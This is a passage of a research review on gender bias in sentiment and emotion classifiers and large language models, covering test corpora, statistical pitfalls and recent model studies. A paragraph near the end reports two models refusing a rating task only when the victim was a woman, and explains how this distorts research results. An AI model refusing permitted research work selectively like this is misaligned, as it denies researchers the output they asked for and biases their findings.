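The systems came from the competition SemEval-2018 Task 1. Fifty teams trained systems on labelled tweets to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet's writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer felt. The teams also ran their systems on the corpus, which the organisers described only as a test set of unknown origin. The teams couldn't tune their systems to pass the test, because they didn't learn its purpose until after the competition.

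Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a paired t-test on each of the 219 submissions:

t = mean score difference / (standard deviation of the score differences / √1,584)

A large t in either direction means chance alone is unlikely to explain the mean difference. But with hundreds of tests, some will look significant by chance. The two researchers ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race per submission, so they divided the usual 5 percent threshold by 438. They counted a system as biased only if its p-value was below about 0.0001, which requires a t of roughly 3.9.

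### Results for 219 systems

| Predicted quantity | Female versions higher | Male versions higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |

In total, 167 of the 219 submissions showed a significant difference. Of the 36 valence systems, 22 scored the female versions as more positive and 9 scored the male versions as more positive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect the results with common stereotypes, such as women being more emotional and situations involving men being more frightening. The results for joy and fear fit these stereotypes well, but those for sadness don't, since the systems divided almost evenly.

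The differences were mostly small, averaging at most 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 among systems with a significant bias. That figure overstates the overall effect because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged separately the pairs that favoured women and those that favoured men. For the 22 valence systems that favoured women, the average was 0.023 across pairs where the female version scored higher and −0.013 across pairs where it scored lower. If the female version scored higher in three quarters of the pairs, the overall mean would be 0.75 × 0.023 − 0.25 × 0.013, or 0.014. If we again suppose that 40 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's mention a woman, a shift of 0.014 would change the gap between female and male writers by less than 0.003.

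Scores for a single pair could differ far more, by as much as 0.34 when one word or phrase changed. One system's score differences spanned a range of 0.57. These differences matter to someone who uses a score to decide how to handle one message, such as which customer complaint to answer first.

On the neutral sentences alone, only 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant difference. Five valence systems favoured the female versions, none favoured the male ones, and 31 showed no significant difference. The average differences for valence were still slightly larger on the neutral sentences (0.025 and −0.017) than on the whole corpus (0.020 and −0.014), so the low count isn't good evidence that the bias needs emotional sentences. The test was weaker on the neutral sentences because, with only 44 comparisons, a mean difference has to exceed about two thirds of the standard deviation to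 be significant, compared with about a tenth with 1,584 comparisons.

### Why "no significant difference" can hide large differences

On the anger task, systems with no significant gender bias had larger score differences on individual sentence pairs than the biased systems did. Where they scored the female version higher, the average difference was 0.042, and where they scored it lower, the average was 0.043. For systems that scored female versions significantly higher overall, the figures were 0.019 and 0.014. The pattern was the same for fear, joy and sadness.

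The t-test result depends on how consistent the score differences are as well as how large. Suppose two systems both have a mean difference of 0.004. In the first, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, so t is 8.0 and the bias is highly significant. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.06, so t is 2.7 and the system passes. Yet gendered words change the second system's scores much more, but in both directions, so the changes mostly cancel out in the mean.

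Most of the systems with no significant difference had done poorly on the ordinary test tweets, so their erratic scores probably reflect low quality. The best systems tended to have differences that were small but consistent enough to be significant. A researcher who picked a tool because it had "no significant gender bias" could easily end up with a bad one. For comparing large groups, though, differences that cancel out do less harm than a small difference in a consistent direction. On the valence task, the systems with no significant difference weren't unusually erratic, but there were only five of them.

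### Women and men at work

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi tested for occupational stereotypes with 800 sentences that express no feeling, such as "This girl is a pilot" and "This boy is a pilot". They combined 20 occupations with 20 pairs of female and male noun phrases. The occupations included some that mostly men do, such as truck driver and mechanic, and some that mostly women do, such as nurse and flight attendant.

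The three classifiers were logistic regression on word counts, a neural network that used GloVe embeddings, and BERT. Each gave the probability that a sentence was positive.

| Classifier | Accuracy on film reviews | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.7% | 0.035 |
| Neural network with GloVe | 84.1% | 0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | −0.040 |

The first two classifiers scored sentences about women higher, as their training data would suggest, but BERT scored sentences about men higher after training on the same reviews. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that the text used to pretrain BERT may have outweighed the reviews.

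The size and direction of BERT's gender difference also depended on the occupation in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person", the women's versions scored 0.039 higher than the men's. They scored 0.132 lower for flight attendants, 0.126 lower for bartenders and 0.116 lower for clerks. The occupation with the difference most favourable to women was "pilot".

One pair of nouns had a large effect on the average. BERT scored "spinster" 0.404 lower than "bachelor". As one of 20 pairs, it accounts for 0.020 of the overall difference of 0.040, and the average over the other 19 pairs is −0.021. But "spinster" is disparaging and "bachelor" isn't, so half of the measured bias comes from a pair that differs in more than gender. The result does show that BERT's score reflects the word's disparaging meaning, which a competent reader would also recognize.

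The Equity Evaluation Corpus has a milder version of this problem. "My husband made me feel furious" and "My wife made me feel furious" differ in the gender of the person mentioned, but they also suggest writers of different genders, since most people with husbands are women. A system that scores the sentences differently may be responding to either difference.

Occupation affected BERT's scores much more than gender did. The average score was 0.99 for scientists and 0.34 for truck drivers, and scores tended to be higher for occupations that pay more. A study comparing how positively people write about women and men could also be measuring this effect of occupation if the two groups had different jobs.

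### Swapping gender in real texts

Later researchers replaced handmade templates with real writing. In *BiasFinder*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) used software to find a person in a film review or tweet, along with every word that refers to that person, and changed all of these together. A review about a character called Jake and "his knowledge of the great outdoors" becomes one about Julia and "her knowledge". The program then fills in many names and records a failure whenever the classifier labels a female version positive and a male version negative, or the reverse.

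The team trained five BERT-type language models on film reviews and again on tweets, which gave ten classifiers. It found 42,349 failures in the classifiers trained on reviews and 124,417 in those trained on tweets. These counts are hard to interpret without a rate. If a template has 30 female and 30 male versions, there are 900 possible pairs. One unusual male name that flips the label produces 30 failures, and the cause may be the name instead of its gender. A small change in the score can also be enough for a failure. A review that starts with complaints and ends with "My score: 10" may be so close to the border between positive and negative that almost any edit changes its label.

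The team's comparison using the emotional sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus is more informative, because all ten classifiers scored the same sentences. Those trained on film reviews produced 22,942 failures, and those trained on tweets produced 2,110. Both groups contained the same five types of model, so the choice of training data changed the number of failures about elevenfold. The corpus sentences are short and informal, much more like tweets than film reviews, and classifiers may rely more on irrelevant cues when a text is unlike their training data.

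Swapping words automatically can also produce nonsense, and a classifier might react to the nonsense instead of to gender. Asyrofi and colleagues asked two native speakers to rate the fluency of samples of the altered texts from 1 to 3. The gender swaps averaged 2.61, compared with 2.03 for an earlier automatic method.

### Other languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to adapt the templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Literal translation would not have been enough because in German, for example, articles and word endings change with gender and grammatical role. The team trained two kinds of classifier on Amazon product reviews in each language to predict a rating from 1 to 5. One kind used only word counts, and the other started from a BERT model for that language.

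In every language, the word-count classifiers were the most biased. They often scored men lower than women, and the researchers think this may be because texts associate men with violence and aggression as well as with competence. When the gender in a sentence changed, the word-count classifiers changed their ratings drastically, such as from neutral to very negative, while the BERT-based ones made many small changes that partly cancelled out. English classifiers tended to be less biased than the others, even with the same amount and type of training data.

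Developers often lack labelled texts in a language, so they take a model pretrained on many languages, train it on English reviews, and apply it to that language. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) found in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* that this usually increased bias. Their Japanese classifier had almost no gender bias when they built it from Japanese text alone, but the multilingual versions clearly favoured women.

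Multilingual pretraining increased gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese and reduced it in Spanish and German, as the researchers had predicted. Spanish and German mark gender in much of their grammar, while English, Chinese and Japanese mark it little or not at all. A multilingual model may therefore carry more gender information into English than an English-only model has, and less into Spanish than a Spanish-only model has.

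The study also shows that the same average difference can come from many small errors or a few large ones. A 3 percent difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.12 points. A classifier reaches this average if it lowers 12 out of 100 ratings by one point, or if it lowers 3 out of 100 from the best rating to the worst. Two of the Chinese classifiers had averages of similar size, but one made mostly small errors and the other often changed a rating from one extreme to the other.

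Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, used versions of the corpus in English, Spanish and Arabic. The gender effects were mostly small, and their direction varied with the model, the emotion and the list of names. When the corpus contained Black and white first names, one multilingual model rated English sentences about women as angrier than those about men (an effect of 0.018). It rated them as less angry with Latino and Anglo names (−0.014) and with Arab and Anglo names (−0.012). All three results were statistically significant.

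Câmara and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of all the sentences instead of comparing each female sentence with its male partner. A system's scores for "ecstatic" and "miserable" differ greatly, and without pairing, this variation can hide a small gender effect. That may be why their English word-count system showed no significant gender effect, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad had found a small one in a similar system.

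### Newer classifiers

In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested 14 popular classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They counted a pair as failed if its two versions got different labels or if their scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used three other collections: CrowS-Pairs, written by online workers; BiasTestGPT, written by ChatGPT; and their own BTC-SAM sentences, which they made by asking language models to produce stereotypes and then reword them.

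| Gender-swapped sentences | Lowest failure rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 1.3% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 5.7% | 13.8% | 20.6% |
| BiasTestGPT | 2.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| BTC-SAM | 3.5% | 11.2% | 19.0% |

The averages in the table come from the rates Kardkovács and colleagues give for each classifier. In their summary, they report 4.7 percent for the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which doesn't match those rates.

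Failure rates depend heavily on the classifier. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets had the lowest rate, 1.3 percent, and a model for tweets about finance had the highest. A psychologist studying everyday posts would have little reason to use the finance model. But the RoBERTa model failed on 10.9 percent of the BTC-SAM pairs, so its low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on other texts.

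Three small general-purpose language models failed on 1.4 to 5.2 percent of the Equity Evaluation Corpus pairs. Gender cues in the request itself may also affect such models. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) also swaps gender, but in image captions.

These failure rates don't show whether classifiers have improved since 2018. The competition systems predicted how strong a feeling was, whereas most of the newer ones choose between labels, and a tiny change in the evidence can change the label. The rates also don't show the direction of the errors. If a classifier fails on 9 percent of pairs, the failures would hardly affect a group average if they were evenly divided between women and men, but they would shift it if they were all in the same direction.

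### Are the sentences too artificial?

*Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a review of sentiment research, calls the corpus a good step but suggests that its templates may be too simple. The sentences average about seven words and together use only 135 different words and symbols. Some, such as "My uncle found himself in a vexing situation," are also unlike what people usually post online.

The simplicity of the template sentences could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is in real posts. A long post contains many other words, which weaken the effect of one pronoun. But it may also mention a woman ten times, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that several gendered words could add up to a bigger effect. The templates also name the emotion outright. When a real post is ambiguous, a classifier may rely more on gender.

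With simple sentences, a difference in scores has few possible causes. More natural sentences are less controlled. In CrowS-Pairs, changing the group can make a sensible sentence implausible. The BTC-SAM sentences contain stereotypes by design, so they probably overstate how often a classifier fails on ordinary text. The failure rates for the Equity Evaluation Corpus fall between those for the other collections, which is some evidence that its artificial style doesn't badly distort the result.

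Tests with more natural sentences would still miss bias that depends on the writer's gender. For example, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) reports higher error rates on men's posts.

### Results that change with the wording

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 variations of the seven emotional templates with much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes my son feel sad" became "My son is feeling sad due to the situation." They then tested a RoBERTa model they had trained on the competition's valence tweets.

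With the original wording, the model scored men significantly higher on six templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh. The result changed for 13 of the 40 variations. Nine went from favouring men to no significant difference, three went from no significant difference to favouring men, and one went from favouring men to favouring women. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tried alternative versions of bias tests on a wider set of models and reports consistent findings.

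This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one template, but less so for anyone who averages over many. Of the 40 variations, 28 favoured men, 11 showed no significant difference and only one favoured women. Rewording often changed whether a bias was detectable, but hardly ever changed its direction. Some changes in significance may also be trivial, since a small shift can move a result across the threshold. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues recommend testing several paraphrases of each template.

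Kardkovács and colleagues also found that rewording a sentence could expose new failures. One classifier gave the same label to sentences about women and men who "felt proud and accomplished" when checking their savings. In a longer version beginning "Feeling proud and accomplished", it labelled the woman's sentence "admiration" and the man's "pride". But some of their other examples reverse the meaning, such as changing a very competitive person into one who isn't competitive at all, so a new failure in those cases doesn't show that the original result was unstable.

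### Are 1,584 pairs really 1,584 pieces of evidence?

The t-test assumes that the comparisons are independent. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, "my mom" and "my dad" appear in 144 comparisons. If a system has learned an odd weight for "mom", all 144 will tend to shift together, and one quirk will count as a great deal of evidence. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi acknowledge that they did not correct for a similar overlap in their own sentences.

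The standard formula for the size of this problem, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, is

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

where n is the average number of items in a group of related items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The corpus has 11 groups of 144 comparisons. If ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 15.3, so the 1,584 comparisons would carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. The t values would shrink by a factor of √15.3, or 3.9. The system with a t of 8.0 in the earlier example would drop to 2.0, well below the threshold of 3.9. Some of the 167 significant results would probably disappear in the same way, and the weak ones would go first.

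A common remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single items, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. But methods that correct for groups usually need at least about 50 of them, according to *GYROval*, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail for grouped questions in small tests. The corpus has only 11 templates and 11 sets of gendered phrases, so it needs more of both, and adding emotion words wouldn't help much.

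The differences measured in the original results don't depend on the t-test. If a system scored the female versions 0.014 higher on average, that difference is correct for those sentences even if the t-test is invalid. Independence matters only for claiming that the system would also score female versions higher on other sentences.

Of the 31 valence systems with a significant bias, 22 gave higher valence to women and 9 to men. If each had been equally likely to favour either gender, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. This calculation assumes the systems were independent, but they were all trained on the same labelled tweets and many used the same lexicons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's word-count baseline, trained only on those tweets, also tended to give women higher valence. The shared bias may therefore come mostly from one set of tweets, and classifiers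 trained on other data could well favour men, as BERT did after training on film reviews.

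## Gender cues in large language models

A general language model can score sentiment without labelled examples, so a labelled set of film reviews or tweets can't accidentally tilt its scores towards women. However, any bias that does appear is harder to trace. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi could count the labels in their training data, but users of a commercial model usually can't examine its training text because companies rarely publish it.

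The request can also indicate a person's gender, for instance when a researcher adds the writer's name or profile to help the model interpret slang or sarcasm. That information can affect how the model interprets every post.

Developers also train these models to avoid offensive answers, which can hide a stereotype without removing it. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) write in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* that efforts to reduce bias have mostly dealt with explicit bias, which is easy to detect. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found less gender bias in models' feedback when the text stated gender openly than when it only implied it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that writing in a style associated with women or men influenced models more than explicit markers such as names. Neither study measured sentiment. If the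 same holds for sentiment scores, deleting names and pronouns from posts would leave writing style, the stronger cue, in place.

Safety training may also create differences. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fulgu and Capraro, in which three of OpenAI's GPT models often attributed a stereotypically masculine phrase to a female writer but seldom attributed a feminine one to a male writer. Fulgu and Capraro blamed the later stages of training, in which people rate a model's answers, rather than the text the model had learned from.

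### Answering as a woman or as a man

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, the best-known study of gender and emotion in language models, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models to take the role of a woman or a man, described an event, and asked for the main emotion they would feel. They did not ask the models to score anyone's writing. The models were GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

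The 7,586 events came from an international survey in which people described situations that made them feel one of seven emotions. Combining each event with three wordings of the role, two genders and five models gave 227,580 answers. The researchers removed answers longer than one word, which left 212,936. The table shows how often the models gave eight of the most common emotions.

| Emotion | In the role of a woman | In the role of a man |
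|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7,042 | 13,173 |
| Frustration | 5,990 | 9,419 |
| Sadness | 10,635 | 6,886 |
| Fear | 12,589 | 10,604 |
| Disappointment | 6,441 | 5,567 |
| Regret | 2,611 | 3,631 |
| Joy | 6,520 | 4,415 |
| Pride | 1,392 | 3,275 |

All five models' answers differed by gender in the same directions, but by very different amounts. The largest Llama 2 model answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman. Mistral 7B showed the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4.

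These large differences in emotion labels almost disappear when the labels are converted to valence. Joy and pride together account for 7,912 answers for women and 7,690 for men. If every positive emotion in the table counts as 1 and every negative one as −1, the average is −0.70 for women and −0.73 for men. Anger and sadness are both negative, so replacing one with the other doesn't change this crude score. The eight emotions cover only about half of the answers, so the true difference in valence could be somewhat larger or smaller.

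Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also compared one model's answers with the emotions that the survey respondents had reported. They give its recall (the share of truly angry events that it labelled "anger") and its precision (the share of its "anger" labels that were right). Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model used a label relative to how often it was correct:

labels given / true cases = recall / precision

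In the role of a man, the middle-sized Llama 2 model had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.51 for anger, so it used the label about 1.8 times as often as it should have. In the role of a woman, its recall was 0.49 and its precision 0.81, so it used the label 0.6 times as often as it should have. For sadness, this ratio was 2.1 in the role of a woman and about 1.0 in the role of a man.

The researchers conclude that the model follows stereotypes rather than people's real experience. The model clearly mislabeled events in a gendered way. But the comparison can't show whether women and men feel anger equally often, because survey respondents were asked for situations matching each emotion. That design should make anger about as common among the women's events as among the men's, however often each group actually feels it.

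Later studies that used roles found similar patterns. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which combined gender with nationality, models gave anger and shame more often to men, and sadness and fear more often to women. They gave joy about equally to both, unlike in the earlier study. *An Empirical Study of Gendered Stereotypes in Emotional Attributes for Bangla* (Sadhu, 2024) reports that the emotions models choose in Bangla also depend on the gender of the role.

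### Why playing a role differs from scoring a text

One event in the survey was "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." The smallest Llama 2 model answered "sadness" when prompted to answer as a woman and "anger" when prompted to answer as a man. The woman who described the event had felt anger, but her sentence states neither her gender nor her emotion, so a human reader would also have to guess.

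The instructions push the model to base its guess on gender. Under one of them, it is critical to answer while "staying true to the characteristics and attributes of this role". A model that gave identical answers for both roles would arguably not be following the instructions. But someone who asks for the valence of a post wants the same answer for both roles, since the score should depend on what the post expresses.

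The difference matters less when a text names the emotion. Suppose a model started from the totals in the table, so that before reading anything it considered anger 1.9 times as likely as sadness for a man and 0.66 times as likely for a woman. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × how much better the text fits anger than sadness

If the text fits both emotions equally well, the model would assign anger a probability of 66 percent for the man and 40 percent for the woman. If the text includes "I'm furious" and fits anger 50 times better than the other emotion, the probabilities would be 99 and 97 percent, so the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 2.

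The role studies suggest that a model's scores may be biased when a post leaves the feeling unstated, as in "Haven't slept since Friday", and the model has been told or can guess the writer's gender. They provide little evidence about posts that state a feeling plainly. To find out how models treat real writing, researchers have to test them on text written by women and men, as Smirnov and colleagues did with emotions expressed by men.

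### The same captions about women and men

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* is closer to text scoring, because its models infer another person's feelings from a description. The researchers started with 1,000 software-generated photo captions, each giving a person's gender, age, activity and location. They made three versions of each caption: one about a woman, one about a man and one with no gender ("this person"). Each of six models then picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

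For each emotion, a chi-square test compared its share of all the labels given to women with its share of all the labels given to men:

χ² = the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are those that would occur if gender made no difference. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Emotions with a significant difference (χ²) | Labels given to women / men |
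|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | doubt or confusion (7.49) | 4,737 / 4,734 |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 4,610 / 4,553 |
| DeepSeek | none | 3,820 / 3,759 |
| TinyLlama | none | 12,356 / 12,531 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | anticipation (8.36), sensitivity (7.09) | 5,869 / 5,843 |
| Mistral 7B | pleasure (7.28) | 3,008 / 2,920 |

The study concludes that most of the models are biased for at least one emotion, but its results show this for only three of the six models. Even the claim about three is too strong. DeepSeek never used one of the labels, which leaves 155 tests, and only four of them were significant, when about eight should be by chance alone. None of the models showed a significant difference for anger, sadness or fear, the emotions that differed clearly in the role study.

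But the test could easily have missed a real bias, because it treats the women's and men's captions as two unrelated samples. Suppose "happiness" makes up 300 of 5,000 labels for women and 270 of 5,000 for men. The study's method gives a χ² of about 1.6, which is far from significant. Now suppose that 260 captions got the label in both versions, 40 only in the woman's version and 10 only in the man's. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, uses just the 50 captions that changed:

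(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

The same data are now highly significant. Ignoring the pairs also makes false positives rarer, which may be why the study found fewer significant results than expected by chance. The results suggest that these six models have no large gender bias on these captions, though they may well have small biases.

The researchers also tried to correct the gender bias in Mistral 7B. Adding "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the request left one emotion just above the significance threshold, and asking the model to explain its reasoning also left one. Showing it a pair of example captions with identical labels for a woman and a man made the bias worse, with significant differences in five emotions. Only further training removed every significant difference. The training used 100 captions, each in a woman's and a man's version labeled with the same emotions.

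In another experiment, one copy of the model was trained on captions about women and another on captions about men, and both then labeled the same 1,000 gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on captions about women used the label "suffering" 79 times, and the other copy used it 20 times. For "disquietment", the counts were 76 and 188. The two sets of training captions described different scenes, so gender may not have caused these differences, but they do show how much a couple of hundred training examples can change a model's labels.

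### Should each emotion be equally common for women and men?

The caption study defines an unbiased model as one that gives each emotion equally often to women and men. This is reasonable for captions that differ only in gender. There is also no obviously better standard, since human judgments are also affected by gender bias. The study cites a 1976 experiment in which people watching a baby's reaction tended to call it anger if they believed the baby was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

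Equal frequency fails as a standard for real posts. If 30 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's posts express sadness, an accurate tool will label a larger share of the women's posts as sad. A tool that met the standard would hide this real difference. The researchers accept that women and men may express emotion differently, and they present equal frequency as a measuring device, not as a claim about people.

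Even for captions, equal totals can hide errors that cancel out, as they did with some of the older classifiers, and a useless tool can also produce equal totals. In the version of *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* published by a workshop in February 2026, further training again removed every significant gender difference. But the trained model gave about 21 of the 26 available labels per caption, compared with 3 before training, and it never used "anger". A model that assigns so many labels to each caption has little room to treat women and men differently. The study didn't compare any model's labels with those of human annotators, so it doesn't show whether the trained model still recognised emotions.

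The researchers also raise a harder objection. If women and men differ in how often they feel an emotion, a model that takes gender into account might guess better. For example, if more women than men are sad, "sad" is a better guess for an ambiguous post by a woman than for the same post by a man. This could be a good way to judge one person, but it is a bad way to compare groups, because the scores would already include the assumed difference that a researcher is using them to test.

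### A test closer to valence

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, asked seven models whether sentences from political news were negative, neutral or positive towards a named person. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, adjusted the pronouns, and repeated the test in six languages. They then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country.

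With the invented names, women averaged +0.03 and men −0.01 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Moving 4 labels in every 100 up by one step would produce the same difference of 0.04. If 40 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's posts mention a woman, as in the earlier example, a tool with this bias would shift the gap between female and male writers by only 0.008.

Gender may not explain all of the 0.04 difference. The models also gave lower scores to Russian and other non-Western names, and the invented women may have come from different countries than the invented men. The figures are also a little puzzling because the highest score listed for any invented name is 0.036, barely above the women's average. Elbouanani and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini, Aya Expanse 32B, and two sizes each of Qwen and Llama 3, all of which are more than two years old.

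### Tests of newer models

Several 2026 studies test newer models, but on other kinds of judgment. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), four models rated the people in posts about personal conflicts on scales from 1 to 10. When the other party was a woman instead of a man, ratings of sympathy for that person were 0.42 to 0.50 points higher, and ratings of harm were 0.29 to 0.47 points higher. Repeated ratings of the same post had a standard deviation of 0.38 to 1.25 points, so the effect would be hard to see in one post but not in an average of thousands.

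*Harsher on Male?* (2026) found significant gender gaps in how GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro framed the behaviour of people in conflicts. The gaps were larger in intimate conflicts than in public ones. How gender would affect these models' valence scores is hard to predict from either result. A model that rates the harm as greater when the victim is a woman might score the text as more negative, while one that rates her as more reasonable might score it as more positive.

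Models may also exaggerate valence for both genders. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 14 models rated descriptions of people, then rated them again with the gender swapped. In both versions, the models rated attractive profiles higher than human raters did and unattractive ones lower.

Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 and found differences large enough that findings about one model shouldn't be applied to another. They asked each model to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00 for abuse, but 7.00 for torturing either. Llama 4 Scout answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered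 7 every time. The questions are bizarre and the ratings are not sentiment scores, but they show that one explicit gender word can still change a recent model's rating by 5 points, despite its safety training.

Two of the models sometimes refused to answer, and only when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 requests about abusing a woman, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 5. Refusals like these could bias a sentiment study even if every score were fair. Suppose 5 percent of the posts about each gender describe abuse and would score −0.9, while the rest average 0.10. Both groups should then average 0.05. If the model refuses the abuse posts about women, the average for women rises to 0.10, and posts about women wrongly appear more positive than posts about men. A researcher can check for this by counting refusals separately for each group.

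A swap test also needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions given to the model DeepSeek-R1, and its answer changed in 14.9 percent of cases. When they kept the gender and reworded a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1 percent, a difference of about seven questions, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to any change in wording.

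The same doubt applies to sentiment studies that count how many labels change when gender is swapped, as some classifier tests do. It applies less to averages, where random changes mostly cancel out. Yang and colleagues tested how models guess people's occupations from short biographies and found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction, even after allowing for the effect of rewording.

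## Are men's emotions detected less often than women's?

When researchers compare a tool's results with writers' own reports of their emotions, they mostly find more errors on men's texts than on women's. Smirnov and colleagues found this with every type of tool they tested. It is harder to say whether the tools miss emotions that men express in their writing or whether men express less of their emotion in writing.

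### What counts as the right answer

Testing whether a tool works equally well for women and men requires real texts by both and a separate record of how each writer felt. Gender-swapped pairs can't test for bias by writer gender.

Star ratings are one record of how writers felt. Millions are available, but they measure satisfaction with a hotel or a meal, which isn't quite an emotion. Some websites let people label their own posts with a mood. These labels come closest to the feeling itself, though people may choose them carelessly or write about something unrelated to their mood. The most common standard is other people's judgement, because developers can pay people to rate any text. These raters judge what they can work out from the text, and they can be wrong about what the writer felt.

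*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives an example from an experiment in which people described emotional events and others guessed the emotion. Most readers guessed sadness for "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt", but its author had felt proud. Agreement among readers doesn't prove that they are right. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), readers' descriptions of the event behind a social media post resembled each other more than they resembled the author's.

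In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how far readers and writers disagree about the emotions in a text. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral" if it expressed none. Averaged over these labels, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29 percent of what the writers had marked. Readers who differed from the writer in at least two of these found 24 percent, and language models found 50 percent. Some disagreement is inevitable with so many labels, since one person may mark "annoyance" where another would mark "anger". But the readers' figures are low, given that most tests treat readers' labels as the truth.

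Labels from readers can completely hide a gender gap. Suppose women and men each label 100 of their own posts as sad, and readers recognise the sadness in 80 of the women's posts and 60 of the men's. A tool that reproduces the readers' labels perfectly makes no errors for either gender when tested against those labels. It misses 20 of the women's posts and 40 of the men's when tested against the writers' own labels.

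### Hotel and restaurant reviews

*Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) tested a lexicon-based tool on TripAdvisor reviews of UK hotels and restaurants. The tool was less accurate on reviews by men, which Thelwall attributes to men expressing sentiment less explicitly. Thelwall found no evidence that separate versions for women and men would solve the problem. This fits the explanation, because adjusting the scores of emotional words can't help with a review without such words, such as "We waited fifty minutes for the soup."

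A trained classifier could learn that people who wait fifty minutes tend to give low ratings. In *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), the same researcher therefore repeated the comparison with classifiers that learned from words and short phrases. The reviews came from UK residents writing about places in England. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, keeping a name only if at least 90 percent of the people with it in the 1990 US census were of one gender. This step removed about 70 percent of the reviews.

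Only about 6 percent of the original reviews gave the lowest rating, but the samples for women and men each had equal numbers of reviews at all five rating levels. Each sample had no more than one review per person. Without equal numbers at each level, one gender could have seemed easier to classify just because its members gave the top rating more often.

For three-star hotels, a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders predicted ratings that correlated at about 0.78 with women's actual ratings and 0.76 with men's. Squared, these correlations mean that the predictions accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in women's ratings and 58 percent in men's. The gap is small, but it also appeared for four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, and at nearly every sample size. Some reviewers must still have been assigned the wrong gender, which would make the gap look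 slightly smaller than it is.

Thelwall also trained classifiers on reviews by only one gender. With training samples of the same size, classifiers usually did best on women's reviews when trained on women's reviews, and often did best on men's reviews when trained on men's. But doubling the sample by using reviews by both genders always helped more.

Thelwall concludes that a larger share of men's sentiment goes undetected. The correlations don't quite show this, because the classifier had to give every review one of five ratings. A lower correlation means its guesses followed men's ratings less closely. If the extra errors were too high as often as too low, men's average would still be correct. If they mostly made strong opinions look moderate, men would wrongly seem less enthusiastic about good hotels and less angry about bad ones.

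### Posts with the writer's own mood

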